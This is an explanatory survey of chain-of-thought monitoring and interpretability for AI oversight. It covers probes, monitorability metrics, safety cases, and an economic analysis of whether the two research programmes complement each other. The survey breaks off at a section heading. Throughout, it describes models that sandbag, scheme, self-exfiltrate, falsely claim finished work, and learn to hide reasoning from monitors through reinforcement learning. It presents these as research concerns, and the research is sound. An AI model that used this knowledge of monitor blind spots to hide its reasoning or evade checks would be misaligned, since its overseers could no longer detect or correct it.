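# How chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability raise each other's value in AI safety research

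## Reasoning traces, model internals and the two research programmes

Chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability are two approaches to overseeing large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many current models write out their working before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads it for signs of misbehaviour. Interpretability studies the numbers a model computes as it produces each word, and tries to work out what information they carry and what effect they have. Both approaches address the problem that an answer alone seldom reveals how a model arrived at it. A model that cheats on a task, or behaves well only because it has recognised a test, can produce output that looks like honest work.

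### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers (a vector) and pass it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further step transforms each token's vector separately. The vectors each layer produces are the model's activations, or internals. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass.

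A trace consists of ordinary tokens. In 2022, people got a model to write one by asking it to work step by step. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) was the first reasoning model to attract wide attention. Reasoning models learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reward usually depends on the final answer, so training shapes the trace only indirectly, much as it shapes the activations. A trace can therefore contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in the answer, including an intent to misbehave.

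### Why hard problems end up in the trace

Within a transformer, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model processes the next token, layer 10 can use only what layers no higher than itself have computed. A result from layer 40 can reach layer 10 only through the text, when the model writes a token and the next forward pass takes that token as input to the first layer. A forward pass can run many computations in parallel, but each step that depends on the previous one uses up some of the layers, so a calculation with more sequential steps than the layers allow must pass through the reasoning trace.

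Complexity theory can describe precisely how written steps extend what a transformer can compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, writing no intermediate steps, can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that very shallow circuits can solve. With T written steps, it can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of T logic gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, written steps helped greatly on tasks that are hard to parallelize, such as composing permutations (finding the final order of some cards after a long run of shuffles), and they helped shallow models most. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), written steps add little if their number grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but they add real power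 on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to that length.

Those theorems describe how difficulty grows with input size but don't give a figure for any actual model. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate such figures in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, each taking at most two numbers, and define its depth as the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Opaque serial depth is this depth measured between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next. Take a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps (multiply, then apply a threshold function). The second takes 4, because adding four numbers in pairs requires two rounds, and the output takes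 3, for a total of 9. The same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the smallest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family and at most 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's upper bound.

The bound holds only while text is the only way for results from later layers to return to earlier ones. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, calculate that no open model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of about 17,000 on their version of the measure, and that the figure has grown slowly in recent years. In one form of latent reasoning, a model would feed its activations directly back into itself, which would multiply its depth by the number of such steps. They also mention that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has substantially lower CoT monitorability than its predecessors, for reasons that remain unclear.

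A transformer's limited depth means that it must write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks, but people may not be able to follow what it writes. Sheffield and colleagues count even a garbled trace as a readable point, as long as its tokens come from training on human text, because they want a measure that developers can compute before training begins. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be legible because models first learn language by predicting human writing, and so tend to use words as people do. They combine the two claims into the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its trace as working memory, and by default people can understand that trace.

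Even this is not a guarantee. The trace might contain the innocent part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They therefore distinguish a model's need to write its reasoning down from its propensity to do so. Much of what monitors catch today may depend on propensity, which training could remove, for example by penalising long traces.

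### CoT monitors and where they came from

A CoT monitor takes a trace, usually together with the prompt, the model's actions and its final answer, and outputs a flag or a score. The surrounding software can then block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case for closer review. In most published work the monitor is itself a language model with written instructions. Its task can be easy because the trace often describes explicitly what the model is doing. Korbak and colleagues cite an example from a model that had obeyed malicious instructions planted on a web page: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

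The idea of chain-of-thought monitoring predates the name. In August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight" on an alignment forum. The plan was to develop tests of whether a model's written reasoning is authentic, build models that pass them, and use automated tools to check the reasoning in deployment and stop any action whose reasoning people would reject. A 2026 history of the field by the Stanford AI Lab identifies *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild* (Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2023) as the first working demonstration.

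Naihin and colleagues wanted to test AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model browse the web and edit files, on the open internet without causing damage. Their monitor, AgentMonitor, used GPT-3.5 to read the agent's written "thoughts" and proposed action, score the action's safety from 0 to 100, and halt the run if necessary. On held-out examples, it caught 98.3% of the unsafe or off-task outputs, and 82.1% of its flags were correct. Removing the agent's previous response from the monitor's input reduced performance more than any other single removal. But the test was mild. The team found nothing unsafe when they checked 100 real outputs by hand, so they wrote the 57 bad examples themselves, and none came from an agent trying to avoid notice.

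Little followed for more than a year. The Stanford history suggests that the subject may have had to wait for models like o1, since earlier models gained little from written reasoning outside mathematics, logic and coding. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the first paper on the preprint server arXiv to use the phrase "CoT monitoring". They found that monitors that read the trace caught misbehaviour more effectively than monitors that saw only actions. They also found that using the monitor's verdict as a training reward makes the trace less monitorable, a hazard Tomek Korbak recalls in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

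Four months later, Korbak and 40 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, published their paper calling readable traces a "fragile" opportunity. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. Developers were using CoT monitoring in production by early 2026.

### Faithfulness, monitorability and a way to score them

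Faithfulness and monitorability are easily confused. A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the causes of the model's answer, and monitorable to the degree that a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what it sees. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a hint that a professor favours answer D, and the model picks D because of the hint. If the trace states this in French and the monitor reads only English, the trace is faithful on this point but not monitorable by that monitor. If an English trace mentions deferring to the professor but then gives a chemical argument that played no part in the choice, it is unfaithful as an account of the whole decision, though a monitor looking for use of the hint will still find it.

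Both the hint and the French come from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper that set out to measure the property across models. It needed a score that does not shift merely because one model misbehaves more often than another. Guan and colleagues chose

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate,

that is, the share of real cases the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that tosses a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets 0.

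The more familiar F1 score, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, lacks this stability. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of guilty cases and 99% of innocent ones has a g-mean² of 0.98 whatever the mix. Its F1 is 0.99 when half the cases are guilty, but about 0.66 when one in a hundred is, because half of its flags are then false alarms.

Scoring a monitor also requires knowing whether a hint swayed a particular answer, which no one can observe directly. Guan and colleagues instead run the model with and without the hint. If it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 percentage points, or about 71% of the D answers in the hinted runs. A monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least that share. This threshold is lenient because the true share can be higher. In their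 example it is 16 in 17, or about 94%, but the comparison cannot recover that figure because some of the answers the hint produced would have been D by chance anyway.

Some of the other evaluations in the suite use problems with only a few valid solution methods, which human experts have listed. Others use coding tasks that cannot be done honestly, so passing the tests proves that the model cheated. Across the suite, a monitor given only the trace did much better than one given only actions and final answers, and a monitor given everything generally did best. Longer traces were easier to monitor. Most of the leading models the team tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

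The clearest genuine misses came from tasks in which the tools were broken and the model pretended to have finished. A lie like that takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write it out in the trace. This result fits the distinction between necessity and propensity, and it also bears on older studies that found traces unfaithful. Korbak argues in the talk that researchers have overstated the problem by testing models on questions they could answer without any written reasoning.

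### Tools for reading internals

Interpretability researchers have several tools for cases where a reasoning trace leaves out relevant information. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is deceptive. A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for, but it needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations the model already produces. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind therefore proposes using probes as a first check before monitors that need more compute.

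Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list. They rewrite each activation as a weighted combination of a few vectors, called features, from a dictionary learned during training. Researchers then work out what each feature stands for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label can predict well when a feature will be active and still name something that only occurs alongside the feature's real role.

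Activation patching tests whether a model's activations affect its answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the same question with and without a hint, then copies an activation from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activation carried information that the model uses. A successful probe alone cannot show this.

Activation verbalisers are models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Some, known as activation oracles, answer free-form questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduced another kind, in which one model turns an activation into text and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair for a close match.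 Developers already use verbalisers in audits before release, but the descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the description attributed a phrase to the context, although the phrase never appeared there.

### Why the two came to look like rival bets

In published work, nobody proposes choosing between CoT monitoring and interpretability. Korbak and colleagues recommend investing in CoT monitoring "alongside existing safety methods", and observe that interpretability needs further breakthroughs before it can reliably oversee AI agents. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents CoT monitoring as a complement to interpretability, not a replacement for it.

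The two nevertheless draw on the same limited supply of people and computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the Korbak paper. Training a natural language autoencoder takes reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and using one requires generating hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. For trace monitoring, OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length is easier to monitor than a larger one reasoning briefly and can nearly match its performance, but takes more computing power to run.

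Arguments over how to share these resources have been blunt. A forum thread entitled *Could mech interp ever be as good as chain of thought?* asks whether interpretability, after ten years of "monumental progress", would beat what reading traces already offers. One commenter calls the amount of effort going into interpretability "a bit strange" given what it is likely to achieve. Another expects further reinforcement learning to make traces less informative but leave interpretability largely unharmed.

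That last reply reflects a deeper disagreement about what future models will be like. If they keep reasoning in readable text, trace monitoring is useful immediately, and interpretability looks slow and resource-intensive by comparison. If their reasoning moves into activations, a trace monitor will have little to read just when tools for internals are most needed. In the comments on Nanda's essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a researcher who works on containing untrustworthy models objects to "unreasonable levels of emphasis on interpretability". The same researcher also doubts that trace monitoring will work on the models that matter, because they may reason in an unreadable "neuralese". Someone who holds both views will not make either programme their first funding priority.

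Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an association of leading AI developers, recommends preferring architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability can offer similar insight. This treats interpretability as an eventual substitute for the trace. The Google DeepMind team thinks the field will probably shift to latent reasoning, because vectors carry far more information than tokens. It wants interpretability researchers to have a replacement for the trace ready, such as a way to translate the hidden reasoning back into natural language. It also wants them to find out what makes today's traces monitorable and what could make them unmonitorable.

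## When two research programmes are complements and when they are substitutes

Arguments over funding are mostly about which programme is worth more, but they also depend on how progress in one changes the value of the other. Suppose CoT monitors improve sharply next year. A research manager might conclude that interpretability now matters less, because the monitors leave fewer cases for it to catch, or that it matters more, because developers now rely on monitors whose blind spots interpretability could find. Economists have a test for telling these two cases apart.

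### The cross-effect

Let c be the level of trace work, i the level of internals work, and V(c, i) the value of doing both at those levels. The marginal value of internals work is how much V rises when i increases slightly. The two programmes are complements if this marginal value grows as c rises, and substitutes if it shrinks. When V is smooth, these cases correspond to a positive and a negative mixed second derivative, ∂²V/∂c∂i, respectively.

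*Direct Complementarity* (Weinstein, 2020) traces this test to Auspitz and Lieben in 1889, and to Edgeworth and Pareto. Economists call inputs that meet it Edgeworth complements, to distinguish them from textbook complements, where a higher price for one input reduces the use of the other. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) uses Edgeworth's version to explain why foreign firms often gained little from copying single features of Japanese companies. On this account, each practice made the others more effective, so a practice copied alone lost much of its value.

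Derivatives suit quantities like hours or money, but many research decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether to set up a team. In the 1960s Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott began a theory that needs only a ranking of the options from less to more. In that theory V is supermodular, and c and i are complements, if for any lower and higher level of each

V(high c, high i) − V(low c, high i) ≥ V(high c, low i) − V(low c, low i).

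In words, raising c adds at least as much value when i is high as when i is low. Swapping the two middle terms gives the same statement about raising i, so the relation is symmetric. If better interpretability makes trace work more valuable, better trace work makes interpretability more valuable by the same amount, even if only one of them helps the other in practice.

Topkis's monotonicity theorem, covered in Yildiz's lecture *Supermodularity* (2024), describes how the best choices change with circumstances. If V is supermodular, a change that justifies more chain-of-thought monitoring never justifies less interpretability work. The theorem assumes that both can increase together, but Milgrom and Roberts point out that some constraints force a choice between a high level of one activity and a high level of the other. A fixed headcount is one such constraint. Two programmes can therefore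 raise each other's value and still compete for the same researchers, so knowing that they are complements is not enough to decide how to divide a fixed budget between them.

### Either alarm, or both

One natural reason to fund both programmes is that each may catch cases the other misses. Suppose a trace monitor catches a share c of dangerous actions, a probe catches a share i, and an alarm from either is enough to stop the action. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss a given case with probability (1 − c)(1 − i). The catch rate is therefore

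V = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − i) = c + i − ci.

A small improvement in the probe is worth 1 − c per unit, because it helps only with the cases the trace monitor misses. This value falls one for one as c rises, so the cross-effect is −1 and the detectors are substitutes.

Now suppose that success requires both parts to work, and that they do so with independent probabilities c and i. The value is V = ci, so a unit of improvement in i is worth c, and the cross-effect is +1. Kremer (1993) models production on the same principle in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, where output depends on avoiding mistakes in each of several tasks.

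| | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Either alarm suffices, i = 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Either alarm suffices, i = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gain from raising i | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Both needed, i = 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Both needed, i = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Gain from raising i | 0.05 | 0.08 |

When c is 0.5, the same improvement in the probe is worth 0.05 in both tasks. When c is 0.8, it is worth four times as much in the task that needs both as in the task where either alarm is enough.

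The upper half of the table also shows that two methods can both be worth having without being complements. Adding a probe with i = 0.7 to a trace monitor with c = 0.8 cuts the share of missed cases from 20% to 6%, which could easily make the probe worth adding. The two are still substitutes, because each reduces what the other adds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more dramatic example. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, the joint failure rate stays at 10%. The independent techniques are extremely valuable as a set, but they are substitutes for the same reason as the probe and the monitor.

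This standard is hard for detectors to meet. If having no detector catches nothing, a trace monitor and a probe are complements only when the pair catches more than the sum of what each catches alone. An experiment in which the pair beats the better of the two shows that the second detector adds something, but not that the two are complements. If the monitor's catch rate is c = 0.8 and the probe's is i = 0.7, the sum is 1.5. No catch rate can exceed 1, so two detectors this good cannot pass this version of the test. Detectors can pass only if they are weak enough alone that their catch rates sum to less than 1.

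The fact that leading developers use both doesn't show that the two programmes are complements, because a company with a large safety budget might run trace monitors and probes for unrelated reasons. Economists have the same trouble when they study which management practices go together, because they can't see all the costs and benefits that led each firm to its choices. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* identifies plausible conditions under which several established tests give biased answers. A cleaner design would measure performance when neither programme is improved, when each is improved alone, and when both are improved.

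### Choosing what to count as value

The sign of the cross-effect also depends on the scale. If u is one measure of value and f(u) is another that rises whenever u does, Weinstein gives the new cross-effect as

f′ × (old cross-effect) + f″ × (marginal value of c) × (marginal value of i).

The second term can outweigh the first. For the task that needs both, taking the logarithm of ci gives log c + log i, and the complementarity disappears. For two independent alarms, the logarithm of the miss rate is log(1 − c) + log(1 − i), so an engineer who counts each tenfold reduction in misses as one unit of progress would find no substitution. Slutsky had noticed by 1915 that the classification depends on the scale used.

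The scale should therefore fit the decision. If every missed case does about the same harm, expected harm is proportional to the miss rate, and the plain catch rate is the right measure. But a developer might deploy a model only if the detectors catch at least 95% of dangerous actions, and gain nothing from a catch rate just below that. In the upper half of the table, the catch rate starts at 0.85. Improving only the trace monitor raises it to 0.94, and improving only the probe raises it to 0.90. Neither is enough for deployment, but improving both raises it to 0.96, which is enough. On this measure the detectors are complements. If the threshold were 90%, either improvement would be enough and they would be substitutes again. Milgrom and Roberts describe the same pattern in company reform, where no single change is worth making even though the full set would be.

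### A safety case whose premises must all hold

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers have relied mostly on inability, the claim that their models are too weak to do serious harm, and that claim gets harder to defend as models improve. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a case with two premises for models that can no longer rely on inability alone:

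1. Without its reasoning trace, the model cannot carry out the dangerous act.
2. If the model uses its trace to work out how, the monitor will detect it.

Schulz's worked example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. The case can hold even if the trace is quite unfaithful. The trace may contain irrelevant reasoning or justifications invented afterwards, and the model may do some harmless thinking in its activations, as long as it can't reason its way to the dangerous act unnoticed. Every other route to catastrophe needs its own argument. If the two premises hold independently with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the case holds with probability p₁p₂, so evidence for one premise is worth more when the other is more likely to hold. This both-needed structure makes the two programmes complements if each supports a different premise.

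Interpretability can most clearly help with the premise about what the model can do without written reasoning. Schulz would test this premise by running the usual dangerous-capability evaluations while preventing written reasoning, for example by allowing only single-letter answers or uncommented code. Such a test can underestimate what the model can do. Meaningless filler tokens give a transformer extra positions to compute in, so the evaluation should supply them. The model might also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. To counter this, Schulz suggests fine-tuning the model on correct answers. This relies on the hypothesis that current models can't hide a capability from that kind of training, which Schulz notes still needs testing.

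All of this evidence comes from behaviour. In a related case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that behavioural tests of a system whose workings are unknown can't alone provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. They reason that evaluations observe what a model does on particular tasks, while the safety claim is about dangerous capabilities it lacks internally. Evidence from internals could help fill that gap, though the tools are immature. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team produced models that underperformed without leaving signs in their traces or outputs. Probes did relatively well compared with methods that saw only text, but the red team also induced behaviours that set off false alarms.

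How strongly the programmes complement each other here depends on how far behavioural tests get without help. Let b be the probability that those tests alone establish the premise about unwritten reasoning, and i the probability that internals work does so, independently. With c as the probability that trace work secures the premise about detection, the case succeeds with probability

V = c(b + i − bi),

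and the cross-effect is 1 − b. If behavioural tests settle little, say b = 0.2, the cross-effect is 0.8. If fine-tuning turned out to expose every hidden capability, b would approach 1 and internals work would add almost nothing to the case.

The premise about detection depends mainly on trace research. Schulz recommends testing whether a model can hide its reasoning as it gets more help: a description of the monitor, specific strategies, private space to plan, automated searches for better prompts, and finally reinforcement learning against the monitor. Schulz cites earlier experiments in which enough reinforcement learning produced complete evasion. Developers would then have to judge whether ordinary training had applied comparable pressure.

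*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a trace can be necessary for an answer and still leave out what a monitor needs. The researchers gave models difficult prediction tasks, including medical diagnoses, and counted the trace as necessary when the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without it. Among correct diagnoses that needed the trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the traces almost never mentioned these influences. Their explanation is that a model may need the trace for one part of the task, such as converting laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single forward pass.

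This weakens the inference that if a model needs its trace, a monitor will see what matters. It doesn't refute Schulz's premise, which is about extended reasoning towards a catastrophe, not every influence on an answer. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable when a property takes many consecutive forward passes to process. Their tasks were benign. Planning an escape from a server may resemble that demanding case more than it resembles a shift in diagnosis, but a safety case would have to show that it does.

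Interpretability could also support the premise about detection. If models start reasoning in a form people can't read, Schulz proposes training a second model to translate that reasoning into text, possibly with access to the first model's stored activations. Readable traces and translated ones would then be alternative ways to support the same premise, so having one would make the other less valuable. The two programmes complement each other in a safety case when they support different premises.

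Google DeepMind's case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which Barrett and colleagues reviewed, has a different structure. The company argues that a scheming model, one that covertly pursues its own aims, needs both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm, so showing that the model lacks either is enough. If trace work supplied the evidence on one ability and internals work the evidence on the other, the two would be substitutes. The reviewers doubt that severe harm requires such stealth. They cite the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, a single change that got through ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. If they are right, showing that a model lacks stealth would not be enough to rule out severe harm.

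### Inputs, combined detectors and insurance

People who call the two programmes complementary may mean any of three relations, and the cross-effect test gives a different result for each.

One programme can supply the other with checks on its results, labelled examples or places to look. For instance, Bürger and colleagues' experiments can show that a patient's sex influenced a certain share of answers but can't identify which ones. The researchers suggest that interpretability methods might eventually measure the influence in an individual trace. Conversely, when a trace includes a remark that the model is probably being tested, interpretability researchers know which tokens to examine.

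A method for checking reasoning traces can't help trace monitoring until some monitoring exists, so the first monitoring must raise the method's value. At that stage the two are complements, but further progress can make them substitutes. Suppose a monitor catches a share c of cases, and interpretability work finds and repairs a share r of those it misses. The catch rate becomes c + r(1 − c), the same formula as for two alarms, so each repair method is worth less as the monitor improves. Interpretability can also tell developers how far to trust a monitor. If they act on its warnings only to the extent that they have validated it, the combined value is closer to a product, and validation is worth more for a monitor that catches more.

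When the programmes combine their detectors, they are usually substitutes, at least if value is measured by catch rate and the detectors' misses are independent. Correlated misses change the figures. But two pieces of evidence can also be informative only together. In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) measure the value of a piece of information by how much it improves a particular decision. For a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, since each is probably worth less after the other. Temperature and dew point tend to be complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and the commuter needs both readings to know whether they are.

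*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme example of complements. Two experts each see one random bit, and the task is to predict a value that is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Knowing only one bit doesn't improve the prediction, but knowing both removes all the error, an improvement of 1/4 on the paper's scale. If both experts instead see the same bit and the task is to predict that bit, they are substitutes, because the second expert adds nothing to the first.

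A lie could produce the first kind of pattern. Suppose a model writes in its trace that the software passed its tests, while a probe indicates that the model represents the tests as having failed. Neither observation is suspicious alone, since honest models also report passed tests and encounter failed ones, but the contradiction between them is evidence of a lie. A system that looks for such contradictions could make trace reading and probes complements, even where two separate alarms would be substitutes. Chen and Waggoner found that, broadly, no non-trivial signals are substitutes in every possible decision. The relation between traces and internals can therefore differ from one safety decision to the next.

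Much better interpretability would make the two programmes closer to substitutes. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines an activation monitor that has access to the prompt, the chain of thought and the model's full internal state. An ideal monitor of this kind can do anything an ideal chain-of-thought monitor can, so a separate chain-of-thought monitor would add nothing. Current probes and verbalisers are far from that ideal.

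Insurance concerns what happens if one programme stops working. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, as well as stacking several at once. Suppose traces stay readable with probability p, in which case developers rely on trace monitors, and otherwise they rely on tools for internals. Then

V = pc + (1 − p)i.

The cross-effect is zero. With p = 0.6, raising i from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.04 whether c is 0.5 or 0.8. The case for interpretability as insurance depends on how likely traces are to become unreadable and how well interpretability tools would work if they did. It does not depend on the programmes helping each other today, and evidence that they do would not show that interpretability could replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

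If developers also run both detectors as independent alarms while traces remain readable, the value becomes p(c + i − ci) + (1 − p)i. The cross-effect is −p, so the two are substitutes. Interpretability can still be a good investment, because it must be able to do trace monitoring's job to serve as a backup when traces become unreadable.

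## Reading activations at the reasoning tokens

A reasoning trace can help interpretability researchers find where to look in a long computation. When a model reasons in writing, its computation extends over hundreds or thousands of readable tokens, each with its own activations, whereas a direct answer leaves researchers only the question to read alongside the computation. They can apply a probe at every token to follow a prediction as it forms, and the surrounding text often gives clues about why the prediction changed.

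### How to probe a trace

Most studies follow roughly the same steps:

1. Run the model on a set of questions, and save each trace along with what the model finally did.
2. Save the activation h at one layer for every reasoning token, or only for the last token of each sentence.
3. Label each trace with its outcome, such as the option the model chose or whether its reply was harmful.
4. Train a probe to predict the label from the activations, keeping some questions aside for testing.
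5. Apply the probe at each position in a new trace and plot its output from beginning to end.

The simplest probe is linear. For a yes-or-no property, its output at token t is

pₜ = σ(w·hₜ + b).

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model.

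A linear probe looks at one token at a time, which is a weakness if the useful information sits at a few scattered positions. An attention probe takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far:

pₜ = σ(Σ aᵢ (v·hᵢ) + b), where aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σ exp(q·hⱼ),

with both sums running from the first token to token t. The learned vector q sets how much each token counts, and v sets what the probe takes from it. For a question with four options, the probe computes one score per option and converts the four scores into probabilities.

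Researchers can also cut a trace after any sentence, make the model respond immediately, and compare the response with the probe's prediction. Doing this after each of 50 sentences produces 50 labelled examples from one trace.

### Final answers that a probe can predict early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used this procedure to find out how early a model's final answer appears in its activations. They studied two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which tend to need several steps of reasoning.

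At each point in a trace, they compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice. The first was an attention probe. The second, forced answering, cut the trace short and made the model pick an option immediately. The third was a CoT monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

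On MMLU-Redux, the best probe for R1 predicted the final choice correctly 88% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe reached 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, about chance. The attention probe and forced answering both did well from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model is already highly confident of its answer but writes as if it were still working it out. On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

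On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually, roughly together. To quantify this contrast, Boppana and colleagues measured how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace, and took the difference between the two slopes. A difference near zero means that both accuracies rise at about the same rate as more of the trace is read.

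| Model and questions | Difference in slopes | Tokens saved by stopping early | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The last two columns show the results of ending the trace once the probe is 95% confident and using the probe's prediction as the answer. A question's difficulty also depends on the model. For smaller models trained to imitate R1, the probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux fell from 73% at 32 billion parameters to 55% at 1.5 billion, which suggests that the smallest models work out more of the answer in writing.

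The text beside the activations helps to interpret a change in the probe's output. On a question about Python syntax, R1 first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that Python 3 behaves differently, and around the same point the probe's prediction moved to another option. Remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" were less frequent in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (about 0.020 per step) than in the others (0.045 per step). But they didn't reliably mark the moment when the probe's prediction changed. For R1, they tended to follow such changes on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, they seemed to come before the changes.

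Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, published a shorter account on its *Reasoning Theater* web page. The page explains that "performative" does not imply deception, because training rewards correct answers whether or not the trace shows when the model settled on them.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about activations. First, forced answering showed the same broad pattern without a probe, and early in R1's MMLU-Redux traces it was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute, since forced answering requires extra forward passes at every point tested. Second, the monitor had instructions not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. On easy questions that R1 usually gets right, a monitor that worked out the answer would often have matched R1's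 choice. The gap therefore measures how long the text goes without showing a commitment to an answer. Measuring it requires one method for reading the text and another for getting the model's current answer, but the second need not be an interpretability tool.

Traces can also have long unneeded endings on problems where the reasoning clearly helps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence, forced an answer each time and recorded the model's confidence. They discarded traces that made little difference to the answer. They call the sentence that produces the largest jump in confidence the commitment boundary. In traces from GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics, that jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A Gemma 4 model often reached the boundary after 13–23% of the trace and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The boundary's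 position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces to see which parts its answer depended on. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary. When they changed 50%, it stayed the same in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively. They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence. Yet changing half the numbers there still changed more than a quarter of the answers, even though the derivation earlier in the trace was undamaged.

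Stopping at the boundary located by a probe saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. But Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are easier to monitor, so a developer who uses probes to shorten traces could leave trace monitors with less evidence. Neither early-stopping study measured the effect on safety monitoring.

### Forecasting a harmful reply

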